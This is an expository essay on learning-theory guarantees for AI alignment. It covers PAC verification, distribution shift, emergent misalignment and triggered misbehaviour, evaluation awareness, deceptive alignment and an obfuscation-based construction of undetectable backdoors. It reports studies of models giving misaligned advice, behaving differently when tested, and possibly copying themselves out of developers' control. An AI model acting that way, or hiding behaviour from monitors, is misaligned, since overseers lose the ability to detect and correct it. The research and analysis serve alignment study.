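Goldwasser also helped bring an active adversary into learning theory. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) describes a seller who has supposedly collected good data and trained a good model, and a buyer who wants to check. If the model is 80% accurate, the buyer can confirm that on fresh examples, but 80% would be a poor result if another model in the same class reached 95%. An agnostic PAC guarantee limits the gap in accuracy between the trained model and the best model in the class, and testing one model does not reveal that gap.

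Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) call this task *PAC verification* in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. A verifier with access to labelled data exchanges messages with an untrusted prover and must accept good models and reject bad ones.

Suppose the seller offers a cut-off for predicting exam results from homework grades, and its error rate is 11%. The seller can help the buyer check that no cut-off is much better by pointing out that 10% of students have grades below 50 and pass, while another 10% have grades above 60 and fail. A cut-off of 50 or more gets the first group wrong, and a lower one gets the second group wrong, so every cut-off has an error rate of at least 10%. The buyer can estimate the size of both groups from a fresh sample without searching for the best cut-off, and would catch a seller who invented the figures.

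The buyer could easily learn a single cut-off too. But for some larger classes, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that verification takes far fewer examples than learning. They also give a protocol in which the prover chooses inputs and asks for their labels while the verifier uses only random examples. For another class, though, verification takes about as many examples as learning.

There is also a limit to how many samples verification can save compared with learning. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, prove that verification needs at least on the order of √d/ε² samples, where d is the VC dimension, while learning needs on the order of d/ε². With a VC dimension of one million, verification could at best use about 1,000 times fewer samples, ignoring constants.

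PAC verification is closer to cryptography than the margin certificate is, because its guarantee holds against a prover who lies strategically. The verifier does not need to know how the seller trained the model or why it generalizes. But like other PAC guarantees, it could accept the grass detector on farm pictures. Shafer lists alignment against malicious and deceptive AI as a future direction in the abstract of his talk *From Learning Theory to Cryptography*.

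### How much theory an empirical field needs

Kosoy, who wants to build a theory of agents, explicitly makes the comparison with cryptography. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that a mathematical theory would let researchers build models in which they can prove that a design is aligned, or at least state rigorous and well-supported conjectures. The remaining doubt would then be about the model's assumptions, which Kosoy thinks is much better than relying on a chain of heuristic steps, each with its own unstated assumptions. She adds that a provably secure protocol does not help someone who uses their birthday as a password, so people would have to check the assumptions carefully, perhaps with help from physics or cognitive science.

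This is a good argument for stating assumptions, but the ones in her own programme differ from quadratic residuosity, which concerns numbers and which any mathematician can study. Delegative reinforcement learning assumes that a human advisor never makes an irreversible mistake. Whether that holds depends on the person and the situation, so a proof can make the assumption explicit but not more credible.

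Kosoy also argues that a theory's concepts can help people reason even without proofs. For example, someone who knows what heat, work and entropy are can reason better about engines without calculating anything. Learning theory already helps in this way, since the distinction between a model's risk and its training loss is useful even to people who never compute a bound.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak knows this kind of theory well but planned to include little of it in his Harvard course on AI safety. In *Call for suggestions*, his 2025 forum thread about the course, a commenter recommended work on how an agent can trust a more capable one. Barak replied that verifying a stronger agent's actions was close to his background in interactive proofs, but that he planned to keep the course "very empirical". The commenter answered that no rigorous empirical science exists without some theory,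 and that Barak had not taught cryptography, which like AI safety involves adversaries, in a purely empirical way.

The reply has a point, since an experiment on secrecy is hard to interpret until someone has defined what counts as a leak. But it understates how empirical cryptography is. Confidence in the AES cipher comes from years of failed attacks, not from a proof that breaking it is at least as hard as solving a problem like factoring. The commenter was also unsure that theory could arrive in time, and worried that a full account of reasoning under limited computing power might be as hard to develop as much of complexity theory.

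Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who spent two years working on alignment at OpenAI, is similarly torn. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from late 2025, he described recent progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical. He fears that methods known to work only from experience will stop working when it matters most. But after several years of looking for ways theory could help, he had only a collection of separate problems.

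Aaronson's best-known contribution is a watermark for text from language models. A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Aaronson's method replaces some of this randomness with the output of a pseudorandom function, so that someone with the key can later detect a statistical trace in the text. The probabilities do not change, so the quality of the text does not suffer. The method works for any model whose output is random enough, and Aaronson could design it without explaining how language models work.

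Watermarking succeeded because success could be defined exactly. The method falls short when the goal is less clear. For example, a student can ask for an essay in French and run it through a translation program, which removes the watermark. Researchers would like to watermark the underlying ideas, but Aaronson says he doesn't know how to formalize that.

Aaronson sees the same difficulty in alignment. Theorems about interactive proofs show how a weak checker can verify claims from a powerful, untrustworthy party, but only if the claims are mathematical statements. He suggests that turning "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" into a mathematical statement might be 90% of the problem. If he is right, the missing theory of deep networks is not the main obstacle to a definition. He still wants such a theory for prediction, since no theorem covers what models do on prompts unlike their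 training data.

### Explaining one network instead of bounding a class

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to explain an individual network's behaviour from its weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the plan as one ARC researcher personally sees it. ARC would record the structure that appears in the network's weights during training and use it to estimate how often the network will fail catastrophically. It would then train the network to lower that estimate, so developers would not have to wait for a catastrophic failure to turn up in testing.

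ARC calls such estimates *mechanistic*, and its rule for them forbids the basic inference of statistical learning theory. Researchers may never assume that behaviour they haven't seen resembles behaviour they have seen, so they can't conclude from a low loss on 100 random inputs that the average loss is low.

ARC's example is the share of numbers up to 2^30 that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose 540 out of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers do. A statistician would estimate the share at 54%. A mechanistic estimator starts from a heuristic argument that even and odd counts are equally common and that each number is independent of the others. It corrects this only for the 1,000 numbers checked, which gives 50.000004%. This estimate is only as good as the heuristic, but if the heuristic is wrong, ARC expects that someone can find a structural reason why and add it to the estimator.

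With this approach, ARC can estimate the average output of simple networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs more efficiently than by sampling. Doing the same for trained networks is much harder because their weights are not random.

Paul Christiano proposed the *No-Coincidence Conjecture* while he was at ARC to make precise the expectation that a structural reason exists. If a network that turns 40 input bits into 20 numbers has random weights, and its outputs behave as if they were random too, about one input in a million makes all 20 numbers negative. There are 2^40 inputs, so roughly a million of them should do this. It would be an enormous coincidence if none did, unless something about the network's weights prevented it. Christiano conjectures that for every network with no such input, there is a short piece of evidence, quick to check, that distinguishes it from a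 random network with high confidence.

This has the right form for a founding assumption because it is precise and mathematicians can try to refute it. It is not yet as well established as the assumption that factoring is hard. Aaronson doubts it because he suspects that when a network has this property, the reason will usually be inscrutable. He and his student John Dunbar have so far worked out for which random networks the question makes sense. It doesn't make sense for some common designs, where a random network gives nearly the same output for every input.

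Cryptography also creates an obstacle for ARC. Most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, nobody could explain its behaviour by studying the finished network, which is why ARC wants to watch training. ARC's researcher admits that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning.

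ARC makes one exception to its rule against sampling, for the distribution of inputs. Researchers must learn this distribution from data because nobody can work out from a network's weights how often, for example, people ask for help with homework. The researcher considers this safe because nothing has shaped the inputs to fool the network's developers, as training may have done to the network.

The plan also requires a mathematical function that scores how good each output is, and the researcher calls this the most neglected part of ARC's work.

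## Can a guarantee tied to one distribution describe behaviour in deployment?

ARC lets its researchers sample inputs because nothing has shaped those inputs to fool them. But inputs can change without anyone intending to mislead the researchers, and a PAC guarantee then bears on the new inputs only if something connects them to the old ones.

### Data that fit more than one concept

In *Magical Categories*, a 2008 essay, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky retells a story about a neural network that the US Army supposedly trained to spot camouflaged tanks. He never found an original source, and the story may not be true. The researchers had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of them, and it classified the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The photographers had taken the tank pictures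 on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

The researchers' test was valid, but only for photographs in which the weather indicates whether a tank is present. If a classifier labels 100 fresh examples of this kind correctly, its error rate on such photographs is at most 3%, with 95% confidence.

Yudkowsky explains the problem by counting the concepts a learner could choose from. There are 2^65536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept labels every image "yes" or "no", so there are 2^(2^65536) concepts. A learner with no preference among them would have to see every image with its label, because either label would remain possible for any image it hadn't seen. How a learner labels new images therefore depends on its inductive bias, and whether those labels are correct depends on what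 people want.

Yudkowsky was criticizing a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to train simple machines to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then use what they learned as the values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky said that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would easily tell these from real smiles. Yudkowsky answered that being able to tell two things apart doesn't settle which of them belongs in the category. A training set of smiles, frowns, cats and boats is consistent with both a concept that includes the microscopic faces and one that excludes them. People also draw the line differently. For example, someone sorting artworks might count the Mona Lisa as smiling.

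The large number of concepts that fit the training data does not by itself show that a network will learn the wrong one. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained could fit any labels, yet they generalized well when the labels were true. The essay also ridicules the idea of training a network on winning games to produce a chess player, but networks trained on records of games now play chess. Current language models can explain why microscopic smiley faces don't make people happy. So inductive bias, with enough data, can pick out a human concept from an enormous number of rivals. But a model that has learned the intended concept may still not act on it in a new situation.

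In some situations the designers' intention is unsettled. Yudkowsky points out that nobody could learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether switching off a patient's life support is murder. Nobody who labelled those pictures would have had life support in mind. A definition of aligned generalization that covers such cases needs a way to decide what the designers intend in them.

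### Learning without a fixed distribution

Uniform convergence gives no guarantee once the inputs come from a different distribution. *Online learning* assumes no distribution, so an adversary may choose the inputs. At each step the learner receives an input, gives an answer, and then sees the correct one.

Suppose a class contains 2^1000 functions, one of which is always right. The learner gives the majority answer of the functions that have made no mistakes so far. Each mistake by the learner eliminates at least half of the remaining functions, so it makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long it runs. If no function in the class is perfect, a learner that weights each function by its record makes, in expectation, at most about 18,600 more mistakes than the best function over a million steps.

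A regret bound for online learning improves on uniform convergence because it still holds when the inputs change, for example from farms to beaches. However, it requires somebody to supply the right answer after each step, and it doesn't limit when the mistakes occur. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that online training can reduce distribution shift but that its regret bounds still allow single errors. A learner may well make such an error on a pivotal decision if it has seen nothing like it before.

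In *active learning*, the learner chooses which inputs to ask about. One question about a picture of a cow on sand distinguishes a rule that detects cows from one that detects grass, which ten million farm pictures might never do. Ideally, each answer eliminates half of the remaining functions, so 1,000 questions are enough to find the right one among 2^1000.

But some classes contain no such questions. Let h be the intended rule. For each possible input z, define a rival rule that differs from h only there:

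h_z(x) = 1 − h(x) if x = z, and h(x) otherwise

With a million possible inputs, there are a million rivals to h. A question about z eliminates only h_z, so the learner has to ask about all million inputs to be certain of h. If each question eliminated half the remaining rivals, 20 questions would be enough.

If all inputs are equally likely, each rival is wrong only once in a million and correctly counts as almost perfect under a PAC guarantee. It becomes dangerous if z, the input it gets wrong, is common in deployment, or if somebody who knows z sends it on purpose. A preference for short descriptions removes most of these rivals, because specifying one image out of 2^65536 usually takes about 65,536 bits. It helps less with an exception like "unless the picture is entirely white", which takes only a few bits to describe.

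### How far a bound can stretch

In one simple case, a guarantee for one distribution also limits the risk under another. If no kind of situation is more than five times as likely in deployment as in training, and the right answers stay the same, a model with a risk of 1% in training has a risk of at most 5% in deployment. Developers can therefore tolerate some change in how often familiar situations occur. This bound doesn't apply to the cow detector, because the farm cameras never recorded a beach.

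Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied learners with many labelled examples from a *source* distribution and few or none from the *target* distribution, where people will use the classifier. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), which applies their theory to text, writes their bound as follows, for every function h in a class:

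target risk of h ≤ source risk of h + ½·d(S, T) + β

The term ½·d(S, T) is the largest difference, over all pairs of functions in the class, between how often the two functions disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. The last term, β, is the lowest sum of source and target risk that any single function in the class achieves.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) outlines the proof. Let h\* be the function that achieves β.

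1. When h is wrong on a target example, either h\* is wrong too or the two disagree. So the target risk of h is at most the target risk of h\* plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus ½·d(S, T).
3. When they disagree on a source example, at least one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source risks.

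Adding these up gives the bound.

Suppose the class contains only the cow rule, which is always right, and the grass rule. They disagree on 1% of farm pictures and on 50% of beach pictures, because half of the beach pictures show a cow and none shows grass. Then ½·d(S, T) is 0.49, and β is zero. The bound on beach error is 50% for the grass rule, which is its actual error rate, and 49% for the cow rule, which makes no mistakes on beaches. The bound correctly shows that something could go wrong, but it is nearly the same for both rules, so it is little help in telling which one fails.

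For a network that can memorize anything, the bound is vacuous. Such a network can tell sand from grass, so its class contains two functions that agree on every farm picture and disagree on every beach picture. Then ½·d(S, T) is 1, and the network's error rate on beaches is at most 100% plus its error rate on farms. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) concludes that a source classifier will generalize less well when d and β are larger, but larger values necessarily worsen only the guarantee, as the cow rule shows.

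A team can estimate d from unlabelled pictures, but β depends on the target's labels. If β is large, no function in the class does well on both distributions. In that case, adaptation from this source to this target is impossible, according to *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015).

Some methods try to shrink d by training a network to represent the source and target so similarly that no classifier can tell them apart. This might help with the cow pictures by removing the background. But as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, whatever distinguishes the two distributions may also be relevant to the labels, and making inputs look alike cannot create information the source never contained.

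Suppose one client wants a smile detector that counts painted smiles, such as the Mona Lisa's, and another wants one that ignores them. Both supply the same photographs of living people, with the same labels. Any answer the detector gives for a smiling portrait is then wrong for one of the clients. If smiling portraits make up 20% of the pictures the detector sees in deployment, its error rates for the two clients add up to at least 20%, so at least one client gets an error rate of 10% or more. Training on more photographs of living people would not lower this minimum.

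### Learners that can decline to answer

A learner can avoid some of these errors by not answering. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give the learner labelled training examples and unlabelled test examples that may come from anywhere. The learner finds a function that fits the training data, then searches its function class for another that also fits but disagrees with the first on many test examples. It abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search until no such function is left.

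With a VC dimension of 100 and a million examples of each kind, the learner makes errors on about 1% of test inputs and abstains on about 1% of inputs like those in training, ignoring constants and logarithms. This holds even if an adversary chose the test inputs. The guarantee requires that some function in the class label both training and test inputs correctly, and that the class be small enough for the training data to rule out most of the alternatives. A network that can memorize anything can fit the training data and still label beaches either way, so this learner would abstain on all beaches.

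*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) describes a learner that accepts or rejects the new distribution as a whole. The learner compares training inputs with unlabelled test inputs and issues a classifier only if they pass a test. The inputs must pass with high probability when both sets follow the same distribution, and whenever they pass, the classifier must have a low error rate on the new distribution. The paper gives efficient algorithms for simple classes such as halfspaces (the higher-dimensional version of splitting a plane with a line) and decision trees. These algorithms require the training inputs to follow a convenient distribution, such as a normal distribution, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs or conversations.

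*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a 2021 forum post by the researcher Abram Demski, discusses a version that people could try with large networks. A developer trains 100 networks from different starting points and uses an answer only when they all agree. Otherwise the system asks a person, and the developer discards the networks that were wrong. If at least one network is always right and harmless, a harmful one can't control the answer, because it can only agree with the good network or cause the system to ask a person. But if all 100 networks rely on grass to recognize cows, they will all miss a cow on a beach, and the system won't ask a person because the networks agree.

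AISI points out that abstaining also limits what an overseer can learn in training, because the overseer no longer sees how the model would have answered the difficult inputs it declines. Its list of open problems includes how to let agents pass on unsafe questions while the overseer still learns as much as possible and total regret stays bounded.

### Trained systems that took the other path

The standard experiment on this problem is from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so its skills had generalized but its goal had not. When they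 placed the coin at random in a small percentage of training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

The CoinRun agent is small and old, and its mistake is easy to understand because going right and getting the coin earned the same reward in training. The mouse that learned to seek a corner instead of cheese made the same kind of mistake. Language models have since generalized in ways that few people would have predicted from the training data.

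In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. Some of its answers recommended that AI enslave humans, and others gave malicious advice. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while none of the original GPT-4o's were. On a broader set, about 6% were misaligned.

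A control experiment makes it hard to attribute this to the insecure code alone. The researchers kept the assistant's insecure code but changed the user's requests to say it was for a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain marker appeared in the prompt. It gave misaligned answers to other questions when the marker was present, and almost never without it. Someone testing that model without knowing about the marker would have found very little wrong, much as a question about any input except z fails to expose the rival rule h_z.

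Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI found the same year that training on a few hundred benign examples could largely reverse it. These results suggest that models learn a general disposition more readily than a bad habit confined to one subject. If so, narrow training in good conduct might also spread to other subjects, which could help designers. But the developers could not have used any bound on the error rate for code to predict whether answers about politics or medicine would be aligned.

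A test can also differ from deployment simply because it is a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be an evaluation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, gave a randomly chosen evaluation a higher score than a randomly chosen real transcript about 83% of the time. The human baseline was 92%.

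A figure of 83% is enough to invalidate a certificate. It implies that some cut-off flags evaluations at least 41 percentage points more often than real use. A model that behaved well only when it flagged an input as an evaluation would therefore fail at least 41 points more often in deployment than in testing. The experiment measured whether models can tell evaluations from real use, and it gives no evidence that they behave this way.

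There is some evidence that recognizing a test affects a model's behaviour. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model said it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with such remarks, misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common. Models have become much more capable since then, so the 13% figure probably understates how well current models recognize tests. Drawing fresh requirements for the margin certificate doesn't solve the problem if they all look like evaluations.

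### Widening the distribution or studying the bias

The most practical response is to train and test on more varied situations, and the CoinRun result supports it. Adding beach pictures would similarly fix the cow detector. Aligned-PAC learning extends this idea to a distribution over requirements. AISI asks whether developers could use a model's own knowledge to construct contexts where it would behave maliciously. If they could, the resulting data might resemble deployment closely enough to reduce the distribution shift.

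This approach works when a person or program can produce the missing situations. Yudkowsky objects that people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases a powerful system would meet. He thinks solving the problem requires abandoning induction from human-labelled data altogether. That conclusion seems too strong given what language models have learned from text, but his objection is a fair warning against assuming that a varied list of situations is complete.

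AISI considers understanding inductive bias the most promising approach. Many functions can fit the same training data, and according to its agenda, the one a model learns depends on the optimizer, the network's design, the order of the data and even how the developers split text into tokens. Deployment always brings new distributions, so these biases govern behaviour there more than the training loss does. AISI therefore wants researchers to find out which design choices favour robust concepts and which favour fragile shortcuts or deception.

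AISI describes this science as being at an early stage. Researchers mostly explain failures on new distributions after they happen, usually by saying that the model "latched onto a brittle shortcut". AISI asks for quantitative theories that could have predicted such failures, starting with the simplest toy setting in which the wrong generalization is the most probable. Other open questions are whether learning coefficients can predict sudden changes in a model's honesty, and whether anyone can derive an upper limit on how fast further fine-tuning erases safety training.

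Demski examines whether the most familiar inductive bias, a preference for simplicity, would favour harmless models. He is concerned with *mesa-optimizers*, trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal. A rich class of functions contains harmful mesa-optimizers, some of which will score very well in training. So training might return one, and nobody knows how to show that the chance of this is small.

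One might expect a harmful mesa-optimizer to be more complex than a harmless model, since it has to represent a goal and a plan as well as the world. Demski gives reasons to doubt this:

- A model that predicts human text already has to represent goals and planning, because people have goals and make plans. A mesa-optimizer could reuse that machinery at little extra cost. It may even be possible to turn any harmless program into a harmful one by inserting a short piece of code.
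- Favouring fast programs rules out only very slow searches. Clever algorithms often replace a search that would take exponential time with something much quicker, and a preference for speed would select them.
- One can combine the two measures by charging one bit each time the running time doubles. A million steps then cost only about 20 bits, so computing a 40-bit answer in a million steps is cheaper than storing it. Charging more for time doesn't clearly help, because a system that runs for years can spread a harmful computation over all its steps.

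This shows, as Demski claims, that the argument for the safety of simple models has gaps, but it doesn't show that these models are dangerous. He thinks too many people try to refute particular stories about how mesa-optimizers arise, instead of giving the missing positive argument that they won't.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues would look inside the model instead. They compare AI development to industrial chemistry, in which engineers control the ingredients and conditions to get the product they want. Unlike those engineers, however, AI developers do not know the properties of their product in advance.

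A definition could count a model as aligned only if it has the right kind of internal structure. Two of the operational definitions Demski suggests partly do this. One would prohibit computation in deployment that is too sophisticated, and the other would look for explicit representations of goals. Either could apply to every input at once. But he says it would take more research to show that ruling out these structures also rules out the harmful behaviour. Banning sophisticated computation would also exclude many useful systems.

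His first suggestion is to treat harmful behaviour after deployment as generalization error. He notes that this connects the problem to existing learning theory, and that a sufficiently strong guarantee of generalization would rule out such behaviour whatever its internal cause. Generalization error seems the better basis for a definition, because a model that behaves as intended everywhere has done what its designers wanted, even if its internal structure is unfamiliar. The designers can then use internal structure as evidence about situations they can't test.

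In a comment on the post, John Wentworth argued that an objective isn't well defined without a distribution. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" in the data has the same effect as swapping them in the loss, so there is no clear line between a bad objective and bad training data. On this view, if a cow detector trained only on farm pictures fails on beaches, its designers failed to specify what they wanted. Demski replied that training usually takes place without enough information to score every candidate properly. The search and the prior fill in what is missing, and he thinks that is where to look for mesa-optimizers.

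Wentworth seems right about definition, since the designers must name the situations in which they want the model to behave well. Demski seems right about prediction, since they have to train the model before they can sample all those situations. For example, "an error rate of at most 2% on the pictures this detector is given next year" is an exact standard, although nobody can sample those pictures today. The owner can check it during the year by labelling a random selection of incoming pictures. If the detector met the standard in June, concluding that it will also meet it in July requires an assumption about how July's pictures differ from June's.

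## Can average-case guarantees cover rare or hidden failures?

Even if a cow detector's July pictures come from the same distribution as its June pictures, a PAC guarantee allows it to fail on a share ε of them and doesn't specify which ones. The detector's owner can tolerate a few missed cows, but the same error rate is much harder to accept in a system whose worst mistake nobody can undo.

### Three million tests without a failure

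A system that fails each independent test with probability p passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose a team wants 95% confidence that p is below one in a million. It must run enough tests that a system with a higher failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

n = ln 20 / p = 2.996 / 0.000001, or about 3 million

Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.8 trillion tests to measure a failure rate to within one in a million. The team needs far fewer because it accepts only a perfect score, so the number of tests grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². (The margin certificate Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose for requirements saves tests in the same way.) But requiring a perfect score can reject good systems. One with a failure rate of one in ten million has a 26% chance of failing at least one of the 3 million tests.

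Suppose a system that passed takes 100 million actions a day. If its failure rate is just under one in a million, it fails about 100 times a day, and the certificate is still correct. Lowering the limit to an average of one failure a day requires 300 million flawless tests. Lowering it to one a year requires 109 billion, or three years' worth of the system's actions. The same ratio holds for any period, so ruling out more than one expected failure in the system's lifetime requires flawless tests on about three times as many actions as it will ever take.

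The certified rate also counts all failures equally, whether the failure is a typo in a patient's discharge note or a recommended dose 100 times too high, to use AISI's examples. Failures can also cluster. If the tests sample from a year's 36.5 billion inputs, a failure rate of one in a million allows 36,500 failures, and a news event could trigger them all on the same day.

### When averages are enough

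Paul Christiano calls a setting *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, and only its average behaviour over a long period has a large effect. The period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Distribution shift is tolerable in such a setting. The system may behave badly for a while when its inputs change, but developers can retrain it on the new inputs before the damage adds up.

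The formal version compares the system with an aligned one over T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before developers can train it on the results. The goal is a total shortfall of at most a constant times

ρ · k · √T

Suppose one decision can cost at most a dollar and retraining takes effect after 1,000 decisions. Ignoring the constant, the bound on the total shortfall is $10 million over 100 million decisions, or 10 cents per decision. Over 10 billion decisions, it falls to one cent per decision. But if one decision can destroy $10 billion of value, the bound for 10 billion decisions is more than the whole world economy produces, so it is vacuous.

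Gradient descent satisfies a bound of this kind when the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. A neural network's loss is not convex. Christiano expects a similar result to hold for networks in practice but cannot prove it.

A system can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes. Even if safeguards meant that any large change took thousands of small steps, AI systems could make things much worse if nobody understood those steps. Retraining also helps only if somebody can judge the new decisions correctly.

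In a high-stakes setting, one decision can cause a disaster, as with the traps in Kosoy's theory of agents. An average-case guarantee is therefore not enough, even if the training signal is perfect. AISI counts automated AI research as high-stakes because one error could let a model copy itself out of its developer's control.

This is a problem for *scalable oversight*, which tries to reward AI systems correctly for work that people cannot efficiently judge. In debate, for example, AI systems argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge. According to AISI, the theory of one recent version, prover-estimator debate, shows that a property such as honesty holds in a fraction 1 − ε of cases. If ε is 0.1%, ten of the 10,000 answers behind a research project could be dishonest. Ten random errors might do little harm, but a system that chose when to be dishonest could give all ten dishonest answers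 on the questions that matter most. AISI therefore asks whether developers can keep the error rate at ε in deployment, and whether they can restrict what systems can do in the remaining cases.

### A game about hidden failures

Sampling finds a failure only if it is common enough to turn up. A *backdoor* is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on particular inputs, called triggers, which testers may never draw. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines exactly when a defender can catch one. Cryptographers have shown that an attacker can backdoor some models in ways that no efficient examination of the model alone will reveal, so the paper's defender also sees the input suspected of being a trigger.

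The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from a class F.
2. A random draw from D picks the trigger x\*.
3. The attacker chooses another function f\* from F. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f\* with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and see its answers on more random inputs. It wins by accepting the original or rejecting the backdoored version.

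The class F is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The attacker must choose f before learning the trigger. Otherwise almost nothing would be defendable, not even the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, which has a VC dimension of just 1. An attacker who knew the trigger could choose an f that outputs 1 on the trigger and an f\* that outputs 1 on some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a random input, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it had been given.

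#### Unlimited computing power

A defender with unlimited computing power can predict what the function's answer on the suspicious input should be from its answers on other inputs. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, records the function's answers, and runs a learning algorithm on them to make the prediction. The chance that any of these inputs falls where f and f\* disagree is at most one in five. The defender repeats the procedure many times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote differs from the function's answer on the suspicious input, the defender rejects that input.

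Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class with VC dimension d, the defender loses with probability at most about 15·d·ε. If d is 100 and ε is one in a million, each sample has 200,000 inputs and the defender wins at least about 99.8% of the time.

No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If D is uniform over d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, the attacker can flip the answer on the trigger alone, and the resulting function looks like any other member of the class. Once ε is a large enough multiple of 1/d, the defender can only guess.

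Rare failures are therefore easier for this defender than common ones, which is the opposite of ordinary testing. An attacker who may change only one answer in a billion has to choose a function that is unusual for its class, because the function's answer on the trigger does not fit its answers elsewhere. This helps the defender less with large networks, which can fit almost anything. With a VC dimension of 50,000, the formula limits the defender's losses to 1% only if the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 75 million.

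#### Limited computing power

The method above takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time when ε is small enough. The defender can use any efficient PAC learner for a class to make the predictions, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

Efficient defendability does not imply efficient learnability, at least when programs can consult a shared table of random answers. In a class of functions built from separate parts of that table, any two functions disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore cannot find an f\* close enough to f, which makes defence trivial, but no efficient learner can predict the random answers. This example is somewhat contrived, and nobody has yet found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

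For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, efficient defence is impossible under two cryptographic assumptions. One is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. The other is that *indistinguishability obfuscation* exists, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. The attack goes as follows:

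- The original f is a scrambled program that uses a secret key to give random-looking answers.
- The backdoored f\* contains a "punctured" key, which works on every input except the trigger. The attacker writes the wrong answer for the trigger directly into the program and then scrambles it.

The argument compares both programs with a third, which has the punctured key and the *right* answer written in. The third program behaves exactly like f, so the scrambling hides the difference between them. It differs from f\* only in the written-in answer, and no one with only the punctured key can efficiently tell whether that answer is right. An efficient defender therefore has no noticeable advantage over guessing, even though f\* is wrong on one of the 2^n inputs. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win.

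#### A safety property in the terms of learning theory

Defendability is a clear example of what learning theory can contribute to a definition. Like semantic security in cryptography, it is an exact property defined as a game. The definition does not mention learning, but VC dimension determines when defence is possible. PAC learnability is enough to make defence efficient, and the limit on efficient defence rests on a stated assumption.

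However, the original function f defines correct behaviour in the game, so a perfect defender would accept an f that relies on grass to recognize cows.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which a model cooperates only when it sees signs that it is in training. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model and f\* is the deceptive one. They point out that the analogy is imperfect because a backdoor's trigger is chosen at random, which protects the defender, while a deceptive model's triggers would come from its design and training data. The voting method is also unsatisfying in this case because it relies on learning, and a similar learning process produced the deception.

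Developers, however, know more than the defender in the game, because they have the training data and can watch the whole training process. In the attack on circuits, anyone with the original key could easily find the trigger. Christiano and colleagues would like to see versions of the game that give the defender information about how the function was produced.

### Does computational hardness make mistakes unpredictable?

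A more pessimistic argument starts from online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after every step. *Littlestone's dimension* is the number of mistakes the best learner makes on the worst sequence of inputs, when some function in the class is always right. It can be much larger than the VC dimension. For 1,024 possible cut-offs on a line, the VC dimension is 1 but Littlestone's dimension is 10, because an adversary can keep asking about the midpoint of the remaining range and declare each answer wrong.

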